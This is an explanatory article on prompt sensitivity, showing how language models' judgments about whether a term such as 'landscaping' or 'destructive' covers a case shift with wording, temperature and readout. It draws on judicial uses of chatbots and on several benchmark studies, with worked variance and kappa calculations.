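# Prompt sensitivity and instability of language models' judgments about word meaning

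## What it means to ask a model whether a word covers a case

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give a different answer when the wording or layout of a question changes but its content does not. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Prompt sensitivity also affects coverage judgments, which are a model's answers to questions about whether a word applies to a given case. A coverage judgment may change when someone rewords the question or reorders its options, or for no visible reason when the same person asks the same question twice.

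Suppose, as a running example, that a company uses a model as a coding agent, a system that runs commands on a computer by itself. The company gives it a page of written instructions, including "do not take destructive actions without asking". During a task, the agent is about to overwrite a cached file, a stored copy of results that a script can recompute in a few minutes. Competent English speakers could disagree about whether this is destructive, since the old contents disappear but can be recreated, and the instructions don't define the word.

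The page of instructions is a small specification, a document that describes in ordinary language how its writers want a model to behave. Some specifications are system prompts, which a company places before the user's message, and others are used to train the model. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes one from late 2022, the list of principles behind Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Under one principle, the model should prefer the response that most "discourages and opposes torture, slavery, cruelty". The writers could not list every case of cruelty in advance, so the model has to decide what counts as cruelty.

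### Why people ask

A developer who relies on a specification has reason to ask the model beforehand how it interprets the terms. If the agent counts every overwritten cache as destruction, it will constantly interrupt its user. If it does not, the developer will want to know what else the agent excludes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as a central obstacle to aligning AI systems with natural-language rules. Legal systems address ambiguity both when drafting rules and when applying them, but according to the paper, current alignment methods have no mechanism for doing so at either stage.

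The question also comes up in court. Many US judges give an undefined term in a statute or contract its ordinary meaning, which they usually look for in dictionaries. Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit also consulted chatbots in two concurrences (separate opinions that do not bind later courts).

The first case was the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). James Snell, whose insurance policy covered "landscaping", had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden cap. Judge Newsom could not settle the word's meaning from dictionaries. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to serve beauty would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. His clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and it described altering the visible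 features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. Asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's chatbot Bard gave a similar definition, but it answered the direct question by saying that it depends on how broadly one defines the term and is a matter of opinion. The court did not have to decide whether the installation was landscaping, because Snell's insurance application had disclaimed work on recreational equipment.

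Newsom later thought that asking for a definition was the better of his two questions, because it uses the model as one uses a dictionary. That preference is little help to someone enforcing a specification, because the two chatbots nearly agreed on what landscaping is but disagreed about whether the trampoline counted. An agent handling a cached file needs to know whether the word covers that file, as well as what the word means.

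The issue in *United States v. Deleon* (2024) was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute, without touching him, had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked Claude twice what the phrase means and got two slightly different replies, which he said unsettled him. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The thirty replies varied in length and in their examples, but he found that they shared a core meaning, which was that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He concluded that the variation was harmless and even encouraging, because English speakers surveyed on the street would also express the same core meaning in many different ways.

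That conclusion holds for what Newsom tested, but his test was narrow. He used the same wording every time, although in *Snell* he had recommended that users try different prompts and report the range of results. The thirty replies therefore show how much the output varies under one question, but not how much it would vary across different wordings. He also didn't ask whether the cashier was physically restrained, a choice he acknowledges in a footnote. The replies differ on the question that made the case hard. Most of ChatGPT's examples involve holding, tying or handcuffing, while one of Claude's replies lists blocking a person's path, which is much closer to a robber at a counter.

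Other lawyers and linguists were more skeptical. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues argue that judges should not rely on such "direct queries", in part because very small changes to a prompt can produce opposite answers. Controlled experiments have also found large wording effects. One of them, *Prompting from the bench* (2025), gave models 138 items from an earlier human study of insurance language as yes/no questions. Curl and colleagues object instead that companies tune their models after the initial training, often with text from a small and unusual group of writers, so the tuned model no longer reflects how most people talk.

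This last objection matters a great deal to a court, which uses the model's answers as evidence of how English speakers use a word. It matters much less to the developer with the cached file, who wants to learn about the model itself, including the effects of its tuning. Instability is a problem for both. Answers that change with the phrasing of the question are poor evidence of usage, and a developer who gets yes on Monday and no on Tuesday has not learned how the agent reads the rule.

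### How an answer arises

Before a model receives a user's question, software joins it to the hidden system prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the user attached. The combined text is the prompt, and a change in any part of it can change the answer. Newsom realised later that he had typed his second question to Claude into the same chat as the first, so the model received a longer prompt the second time.

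The software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a high logit is a likely continuation. In an example from Waldon and colleagues, the prompt is "For a long time I went to bed", and a good model should score "early" or "late" above "crackers". Question answering works the same way. The Stanford teaching slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* describe it as giving the model a question and seeing which word it ranks as most likely to come next.

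A formula called the softmax converts logits into probabilities. The University of Washington's course slides *Large Language Models* give the version with a temperature T, a setting that controls how far the choice of words may stray from the top-ranked one. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that, after the question about the cached file, "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" a logit of 1.0, and leave all other tokens aside for the moment. Only the difference between the two then matters:

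p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.0 − 1.0) / T)).

At T = 1 the leading token's probability is 0.73. Halving the temperature raises it to 0.88, and doubling it lowers it to 0.62. As T approaches zero the probability approaches 1, and programmers treat a setting of zero as always choosing the token with the highest logit, which they call greedy decoding. At any higher setting the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

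The invented numbers illustrate two sorts of instability, one from sampling and one from wording. At T = 1, two answers to the same question would disagree about 39 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 is roughly 0.39. Greedy decoding should remove that variation, although in practice repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, but it does not remove the effect of wording. If rephrasing the question lowers the logit of "yes" by 1.2, the probability of yes drops moderately, from 0.73 to 0.45, but under greedy decoding the answer changes from a constant yes to a constant no. In a clear case, with "yes" ahead by 6 points, the same rephrasing would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.992, a change too small to notice in the answers.

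A model has no single output for a question, because the output depends on the prompt and on the rule for drawing tokens. Waldon and colleagues quote the linguist Chris Potts, for whom you have "a system" only once you have chosen both. When people talk about how a model reads "destructive", they mean its output under a particular prompt and rule.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

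The kind of model also matters, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Base models have gone through only the first stage of training, which teaches them to continue text. Curl and colleagues give the example of "What is landscaping?", which a base model may follow with "What is hiking? What is baseball?" because lists of questions are common on the internet. It may also continue in the voice of a rude commenter.

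An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of requests and good responses, and usually on ratings of which responses people or other models prefer. Ordinary chatbots use this kind of model. It will respond to the question about the cached file, but it may add a preamble or a qualification, or decline to answer.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the answer depends on those steps. Developers train them to do this largely by rewarding correct final answers. The probability of a yes is the sum, over all possible chains of reasoning r, of p(r) × p(yes given r). For example, a chain about the lost contents of the file might end in yes, while one about the script that restores them might end in no. Some models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off.

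### Three ways to read the answer

A readout is the rule for turning a model's output into a judgment. First-token probability, the readout that requires the least computation, compares the logits of "yes" and "no" at the start of the reply without generating any text. Another readout uses the first word of a generated reply. The most laborious has a person or a second model read the whole reply and decide whether it means yes or no.

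Researchers began using first-token probability with base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that these models' free text was too hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the listed options by probability. The method can mislead with a chatty model, which may start its reply with something other than a listed option. If "yes" and "no" have the earlier logits of 2.0 and 1.0, and "It", as in "It depends", has a logit of 2.5, then at T = 1 the model opens with "It" 55 per cent of the time, "yes" 33 per cent and "no" 12 per cent. A readout that compares only "yes" and "no" still gives "yes" a probability of 0.73, even though the model would most likely have hedged.

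Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's written answer differs from the option with the highest first-token probability. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions, with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, partly because it refused so often, and in 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

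The problem persists in newer models, though its size varies a great deal. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested five small open models on choosing the better of two responses. This is a grading task, so the results apply to word meaning only by analogy. On one benchmark, the prompt asked for a single character, but three Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off would not have opened with a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs. When the researchers read a verdict from the logits in those cases anyway, swapping the two responses reversed it 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for the verdict the model went on to write. Even a model that does open with a verdict may reach a different conclusion, which happened on between 0 and 5.5 per cent of pairs.

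*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studies how models rate generic sentences, which are statements about kinds, such as "tigers have stripes". It compares the rating a model writes with the rating the model gives the highest probability. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95 to 99 per cent of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58 per cent. Some of the mismatch is technical, because a model writes a number in pieces and the most likely first piece may not belong to the most likely number.

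The makers of many commercial models do not release the logits, so an outsider can only estimate the probability of a yes by asking repeatedly and counting the answers. If the true probability is 0.73, ten trials estimate it with a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish a preference for yes from an even split with any confidence.

The opening word of a reply can be ambiguous when the question is negative. A reply of "Yes" to "Is overwriting the cached file not destructive?" may mean that it is destructive or that it is not. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight recent models in six languages, classifying each reply once by a fixed rule for the opening yes or no and once by having another model judge the whole sentence. The study used short moral stories, so this result too comes from outside word meaning, but the ambiguity of "yes"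 does not depend on the topic. The two readings disagreed on 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative ones. A closer audit upheld the whole-sentence reading in at least 93 per cent of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain ones, so part of the 3.3 per cent is error by the judging model. The models' judgments barely changed under negative questions, where the whole sentences ranked the stories almost exactly as free answers did. Scoring only the first word would therefore have mistaken a different use of "yes" for a changed judgment.

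## Which changes to a question should leave the answer alone, and how instability is measured

A coverage judgment is unstable if it changes when the prompt changes in a way that ought not to matter, so a researcher first has to decide which changes ought not to matter. If a developer twice sends the same question about overwriting a cached file, the model should give the same answer, but its answer may change if she then asks about deleting a customer database. Most rewordings fall between these extremes, and a researcher who mistakes a new question for a rewording will report instability when the model has only answered two different questions.

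### Standards for "the same question"

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, stray spaces, personas and paraphrases to the questions of well-known benchmarks. It counts a change as "semantics-preserving" if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. When a model and three human annotators checked samples, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions passed. This standard works for questions with an answer key, such as those about chemistry, but a borderline coverage question has no answer key.

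Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, use a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt layouts. Two layouts are equivalent if they differ only in capital letters, separators, spacing or how they number the options. Hardly anyone would dispute these equivalences, including for coverage questions, but the grammar doesn't define which rewordings are equivalent.

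A looser standard requires only that a change preserve the user's intent. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, study how sensitive models are to "intent-preserving" variations. This standard can treat questions with different meanings as equivalent. A developer may ask "Is this destructive?" and "Would you check with me first?" for the same purpose, but the answer to the second also depends on the agent's other instructions.

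Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, check the structure of their questions instead. They wrote pairs of instructions for models that grade text. A program confirms that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, that "yes" means the same verdict in both, and that both use vocabulary from the same task. The researchers acknowledge that passing these checks does not prove that the two instructions require the same judgment. In one pair, one instruction uses "factually correct" and the other uses "accurate", and the program treats these as equivalent because the researchers specified that they are. In a coverage question the term itself is under study, so replacing it with a near-synonym is not a harmless paraphrase.

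A consistency test seems to fit coverage judgments best. Two prompts count as the same question if a careful speaker who has made up her mind about the word and the case would contradict herself by answering them differently. Real speakers sometimes fail this test, since wording sways human annotators too, but applying it does not require knowing the correct answers. Answers to reversed questions can also be compared, because a yes to "Is it destructive?" matches a no to "Is it non-destructive?"

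### Kinds of change

The table applies this test to eight kinds of change, starting each time from the question "Is overwriting the cached file destructive?"

| Change | Example | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The identical prompt, run again | Yes |
| Punctuation and format | "QUESTION:" in front, or an extra space | Yes |
| Option order | "Answer yes or no" becomes "Answer no or yes" | Yes |
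| Paraphrase | "Does overwriting the cached file count as destructive?" | Yes, as long as the term and the case stay the same |
| Keying | "Is it non-destructive?" or "Is it safe?" | Yes for exact opposites, after reversing the answer; otherwise disputed |
| Question form | "How destructive is it, from 1 to 5?" | Disputed |
| Framing | "Would an ordinary speaker call it destructive?" | Disputed |
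| Added context | "The script that rebuilds the file no longer works." | No, if the fact bears on the case |

Keying causes problems because few opposites are exact. An action can be unsafe without destroying anything, so a model can answer no to both "Is it destructive?" and "Is it safe?" without contradicting itself. A "yes" to a negative question is also ambiguous.

It is disputed whether switching between a yes-or-no question and a rating scale should leave the answer unchanged, because a scale allows for degrees. A model that rates the overwriting 3 out of 5 could then answer either yes or no without contradicting itself.

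The framing "as an ordinary speaker would" turns the question into a prediction about other people. A court may want that prediction, but the developer does not. If the model has picked up a programmers' usage in which files that a script can rebuild don't count, it could answer no for itself and yes for the ordinary speaker. The difference is evidence of instability only if the specification is meant to use the word in its ordinary sense.

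Benchmark results transfer worst to judgments about word meaning when the change to the question is added context. Romanou and colleagues treat personas and emotional phrases as additions that should not change the answer, which is right for arithmetic. But "You are a database administrator" can justify a stricter sense of "destructive", while "This is important for my career" has no bearing on the word. Experiments on legal terms have used as many as nine question variants, and their flip rates are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of change each variant makes.

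### Counting changed judgments

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of paired prompts on which the model's judgment changes. It requires no answer key, and a model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as stable.

A low flip rate can also come from response bias. Suppose a model says yes to 90 of 100 cases under each of two wordings. Even if the yeses fell on cases at random, the two wordings would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

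κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the observed agreement is 88 per cent and the agreement expected by chance is 82 per cent, the flip rate is only 12 per cent, but kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ratings, a weighted version of kappa counts a one-point move as a smaller disagreement than a four-point move.

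Entropy measures how evenly answers spread over the available options. If p(k) is the share of answer k, then

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k).

For one case asked many times, the entropy H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 bit if yes and no are equally common. The formula also works with a third answer such as "it depends". High entropy indicates instability only when the answers concern the same case. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the formula across different items to detect response bias, since a model that said yes to everything would score 0. Their lowest figure was 0.881 bits, so none of their models came close to always giving one answer.

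### Separating wording from chance

If a model says yes to one wording and no to another, it might also have said no to the first wording on a second try. Repeated runs of each wording make it possible to separate the two sources. Let Y be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let W be the wording. The law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W]).

The first term is the average variance among runs of the same wording, and the second is the variance between the wordings' average answers. If a wording gets a yes with probability p, the variance among its runs is p(1 − p).

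Here are invented results for four wordings of the question about the cached file, with ten runs each.

| Wording | Yes answers out of 10 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Is overwriting the cached file a destructive action? | 9 | 0.09 |
| Does overwriting the cached file count as a destructive action? | 8 | 0.16 |
| Does the term "destructive action" cover overwriting the cached file? | 4 | 0.24 |
| The agent overwrites the cached file. Is that a destructive action? | 3 | 0.21 |

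Overall, 60 per cent of the answers are yes, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The within-prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.175. The between-prompt part is the average squared distance of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 from 0.6, which is 0.065, so wording accounts for 27 per cent of the total variance.

Some of that 0.065 is due to chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of each probability. If all four wordings had the same 0.6 probability of a yes, the between-prompt part would still average about 0.018. It would be 0.065 or more in only slightly over one in a hundred experiments, so the wording probably does affect the answer.

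We can calculate flip rates from the same numbers by treating the observed shares as the true probabilities. Two runs of the same wording disagree 35 per cent of the time, so the repeat baseline is 65 per cent agreement. Two runs of different wordings disagree 52 per cent of the time, so rewording adds about 17 points. For any two wordings with yes probabilities p and q, the added flip rate is exactly (p − q)².

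Suppose the developer switches to greedy decoding. The first two wordings now always produce yes and the last two always produce no. The within-prompt variance drops to zero, so wording accounts for all the variance, and the flip rate between different wordings rises to 67 per cent, even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same as before. A figure for sensitivity to wording therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

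In a related split, Romanou and colleagues separate variance between benchmark questions from variance across altered versions of the same question. They find that the second part can reach half of the total for a given model. Because they ran each version only once, that part includes chance as well as wording, and they describe it as an upper bound. Their Y records whether an answer is correct, but the formula also works for yes-or-no answers. The result also depends on the choice of cases, since any model will look stable on a test set full of cases where the answer is clearly yes or clearly no.

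### The repeat baseline in practice

To separate the effect of wording from variation between repeated runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 880 items to 25 grading models and asked for each verdict four times, twice under each of two wordings. They then subtracted the models' agreement across repeats of the same prompt from their agreement across wordings. All but one of the models ran at temperature zero.

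Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average loss was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement is factually correct, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers repeated the analysis treating companies as the independent units. In that analysis, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers considered meaningful in practice.

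Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" cut the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Yes/no questions have the opposite problem, since the recorded answer stays the same when a model shifts from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

The factual task is the closest to a coverage judgment because it asks whether "factually correct" applies to a statement. But its statements have known answers, so the loss of 5.7 points may understate the instability on borderline cases.

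Subtracting agreement on reworded prompts from agreement on repeated ones can also mislead. On the coherence task, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating for 63.0 per cent of repeated prompts and 62.8 per cent of reworded ones. The rating changed on more than a third of items either way, yet the difference of 0.2 points looks like near-perfect stability. This can happen because noise pulls both probabilities in the formula (p − q)² towards the middle, and so closer together. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result with a repeat baseline below 90 per cent.

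Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same effect when run through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2 to 56.0 per cent. Its repeat baseline fell further, from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent, so the measured drop from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A developer who tests a coding agent's model directly, without the harness, could therefore badly underestimate how often the agent's judgments change.

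An earlier version of the benchmark contained a keying error. One of its templates asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. The scoring did not reverse these answers, and models that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict themselves. The researchers suspected the template because the flip rate was nearly identical for every model.

### Steady averages, unsteady items

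Many studies report only how much a model's average score changes between prompts, which can hide changes in individual judgments that cancel out. Suppose a new wording turns 15 of 100 judgments from yes to no and another 15 from no to yes. The share of yeses stays the same, but the flip rate is 30 per cent because 30 of the 100 judgments changed.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models compare pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, and scored their verdicts against human preferences on a scale from 0 to 100. Across three versions of the prompt, the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than one point. But for a single model in a single language, the best and worst prompts differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, depending on the criterion. In French, one change of prompt raised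 Gemini's score for naturalness from 12.0 to 28.4 and lowered its score for relevance from 58.9 to 47.6. The French set has only 103 pairs, so a few verdicts may explain part of these changes.

Reversing the order of the two responses tests whether a model keeps its verdict on each item. Qwen3-32B had almost no average preference for either position, scoring −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it kept its verdict on only 68.1 per cent of comparisons. Gemini was similarly balanced and kept 86.8 per cent. Mikhailov and colleagues collected one reply per prompt, so an unknown share of the changed verdicts is due to chance. Even so, a developer can learn little about one cached file from a steady average.

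### Whether the instability is an artefact

In early studies, formatting changes produced the largest differences in accuracy. Sclar and colleagues compared ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and found a median difference of 7.5 points between the best and worst layout. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, the difference reached 76 points. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, partly because the models are old and partly because the researchers ranked the listed answers by probability, a method that can select an answer the model would never write. More recent models do better but are still affected. When Romanou and colleagues averaged the worst losses over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and similar errors but only 0.4 to paraphrases. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to such errors and 5.7 to paraphrases.

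Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring produces much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. When they scored Gemma-2 on a set of science questions by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model instead compared each reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the second model.

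Scoring errors of this kind also affect coverage judgments, as the ambiguous "yes" to a negative question shows, but using a second model to score the replies would only partly fix them. The second model in this experiment was given the correct answer. The cached file has no correct answers, so a second model could only classify each reply as yes, no or neither. It would have to do this even for replies like "technically yes, though nothing is really lost", and its classification might depend on how its instructions were worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues raise this last point in reply to the artefact argument. Their own grading tasks use short, fixed answers that leave little room for scoring errors, and the verdicts still change.

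Steady accuracy also does not establish that the individual answers are steady. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The replies were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 73 per cent of the questions. The figure was 88 per cent for short factual questions and 52 per cent for graduate-level science questions. These percentages are not comparable to flip rates, because twelve templates offer many more chances for a change than two. On the other hand, a switch from one wrong answer to another did not count as a change. Borderline coverage cases may well behave more like the difficult science questions than the easy factual ones.

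Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to prompts that don't state the task. They compared ten minimal prompts, which contain no instructions, with ten that name the task and the allowed labels. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B on a multiple-choice benchmark, the instructions raised average accuracy from 43.6 to 57.0 per cent and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 to 0.6 points. Under the minimal prompts, the label tokens often had probabilities below one in a thousand, so the readout compared answers that the model was very unlikely to give. Instructions did not always help, and for a smaller model on a sentiment task they more than doubled the standard deviation. Adding two solved examples per label helped more reliably.

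Pecher and colleagues' advice to state the task and the allowed answers applies directly to coverage questions. It is unlikely to remove all the instability, because the prompts in *JudgeSense* already do both and the answers are still unstable. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that the middle layers held enough information to solve the tasks under either kind of prompt. They conclude that poor prompts mainly disrupt the final step of producing an answer. Repeating this test for "destructive" would require correct labels for the borderline cases, and no such labels exist.

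Coverage questions can also be underspecified because the term is vague. Additional instructions can resolve that vagueness only by changing the question. If the developer adds that an action is destructive only when nobody can recover the data, she has defined the word. Solved examples have a similar effect. In a sentiment task they mostly show the model which labels to use, but "deleting a log file: destructive" also gives it information about where the boundary lies. She may have good reason to include such a definition or example in her specification, but the flip rate she then measures applies only to the new instruction.

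## Experiments on legal terms and ordinary meaning

Insurance disputes are useful for testing coverage judgments because a policy usually defines its terms in a sentence or two, and many claimed losses fit the definition only loosely. In the largest experiment on such judgments, *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues used 138 items of this kind to test whether a court could rely on a model for the ordinary meaning of a word.

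### One question in nine wordings

Each item names a type of cover, quotes its definition and describes a loss. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and the owner claims for a GPS unit that broke in an accident. The 138 items are variations on 46 scenarios from real policies, so they are less independent than 138 separate scenarios would be. For an earlier study, linguists had asked more than 1,300 American native speakers of English about the items, with about thirty people judging each one. They could answer yes, no or "can't decide". The majority thought the policy covered the loss in 84 of the items.

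The models received the same text, then an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word, then a question about coverage. The researchers worded the question in nine ways. All nine count as the same question under the consistency test, but the answer that means "covered" varies from one wording to another.

| Wording | Question (shortened) | Answer meaning "covered" | Share of minority verdicts |
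|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 3% |
| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 5% |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | No | 8% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that "John is covered"? | Yes | 8% |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | No | 17% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that "John is covered"? | No | 21% |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that "John is not covered"? | Yes | 15% |
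| Options | A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 14% |
| Options flipped | A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 8% |

A minority verdict is one that differs from the verdict the same model gave on the same item under most of the nine wordings. The last column shows how the minority verdicts are distributed across the wordings.

The fifteen models were eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, five OLMo, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. For the first token of each answer, the researchers added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and took the larger total as the verdict. They did not sample answers at random, so random sampling cannot explain why verdicts changed between wordings.

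On the plain yes/no question, three models each gave a single answer for all 138 items. Both versions of the smallest Llama answered that every claim was covered, and the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters answered that none were. Three other models each gave the same answer on at least 127 items.

All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of item and model. Five of the nine pairs belong to GPT-4, three to the instruction-tuned Llama-8B and one to the Mistral model. (A caption in the paper credits the three to Llama-70B, but the counts in the table itself place them with the 8-billion model.)

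Much of the disagreement between wordings probably comes from models repeating the same answers regardless of the question, rather than from random answering. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs produced unanimous verdicts, close to the eight or so expected from tossing a coin nine times for each pair. But a model that always answered "yes" and always chose option A would also be inconsistent, finding John covered under five of the wordings and not covered under the other four, whatever his claim. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split exactly five to four on 129 of the 138 items. It may have given almost the same answers throughout, yet two wordings picked at random give different verdicts 55 per cent of the time, because the researchers varied which answer meant that John was covered.

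The largest Llama showed similar biases. When the researchers asked whether it agreed that John was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, the share of claims it judged covered rose by 44 points in the base version and fell by 46 points in the tuned version. The tuned version now judged almost no claims covered, which means that it agreed with nearly every negated statement. When the two lettered options were swapped, the share that the base version judged covered fell from 83 per cent to 4 per cent, so it mostly chose A regardless of what A stood for. The tuned version judged about a third of claims covered under both orders.

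### How much the result supports

Four of the wordings account for two thirds of the minority verdicts. Three of these ask about disagreement or about agreeing with a negative. The researchers acknowledge that one of the three, "do you disagree that John is not covered", is difficult for people too. The people in the earlier study answered only one form of the question, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves across all nine. Without these four wordings, the verdicts on the other five all agree in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for coin tosses.

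GPT-4 was much steadier than the other models. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 items, compared with about 25 items expected from coin tossing. Two wordings picked at random give different verdicts 31 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for all fifteen models together. The double negative shifted GPT-4's probabilities more than any other wording. A model that misread the double negative every time but was otherwise perfectly steady would never give the same verdict under all nine wordings, so the count of unanimous items understates how consistent GPT-4 was on ordinary questions. A disagreement rate of 31 per cent is still high and limits how well anyone could predict GPT-4's verdict without knowing the wording.

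Purushothama and colleagues chose the models other than GPT-4 because they had little or no training beyond the base and instruction-tuning stages. In *Snell*, Judge Newsom had argued that models should know how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of text. If that were enough, base and lightly tuned models should give steady and sensible answers about insurance, and they do not. The experiment is good evidence against his argument, but much weaker evidence about commercial models that have had years of further development.

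### Agreement with human readers

The researchers also compared the models with the thirty or so people who had judged each item. For each item, they subtracted a model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered", then fitted a straight line from this difference to the share of people who said the claim was covered. GPT-4 had the highest R², the share of the variation in human opinion that the line accounts for, at 0.60 on the plain yes/no question. The tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52 on the same wording, and no other model exceeded 0.27 on any wording.

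GPT-4's judgments were far more categorical than people's. The fitted line predicts that about four in five people would say a claim was covered when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", and that about three in ten would still say so when it put all its probability on "not covered".

The researchers turned the scores into verdicts by placing the cut-off where the line crosses 50 per cent human support. GPT-4 then matched the human majority on 83 per cent of items, compared with 61 per cent for a rule that always says "covered". The researchers consider one error in six too many for a court. The 83 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose the cut-off using the same human answers they tested it on. But it may also understate GPT-4's accuracy, since on items where thirty people divided almost evenly, another thirty could have produced the opposite majority.

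One of GPT-4's apparent errors may come from the wording of its prompt. In the scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance covers "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 was almost certain that she was covered, but only 17 per cent of people agreed. The prompt told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside a house surely is one. People may have objected that paint isn't water. The researchers added the instruction about ordinary speakers for the models, so humans and models did not answer quite the same question.

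### Thousands of paraphrases, and a few hostile ones

Nine wordings are too few to show how a model's answers are distributed over all the ways a person might ask. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested far more in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article proposing that courts use models to read contracts, and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. According to the summary in *Prompting from the bench*, the answers varied considerably with the paraphrase, whichever model he used and however he processed its output.

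Choi's paraphrases reworded the scenario, the question and even the disputed term, some of them substantially, so part of the variation he measured may come from models correctly answering different questions. He also tested only five disputes, though with a huge number of phrasings. The nine wordings in the insurance experiment match each other closely, but few people would use them in conversation.

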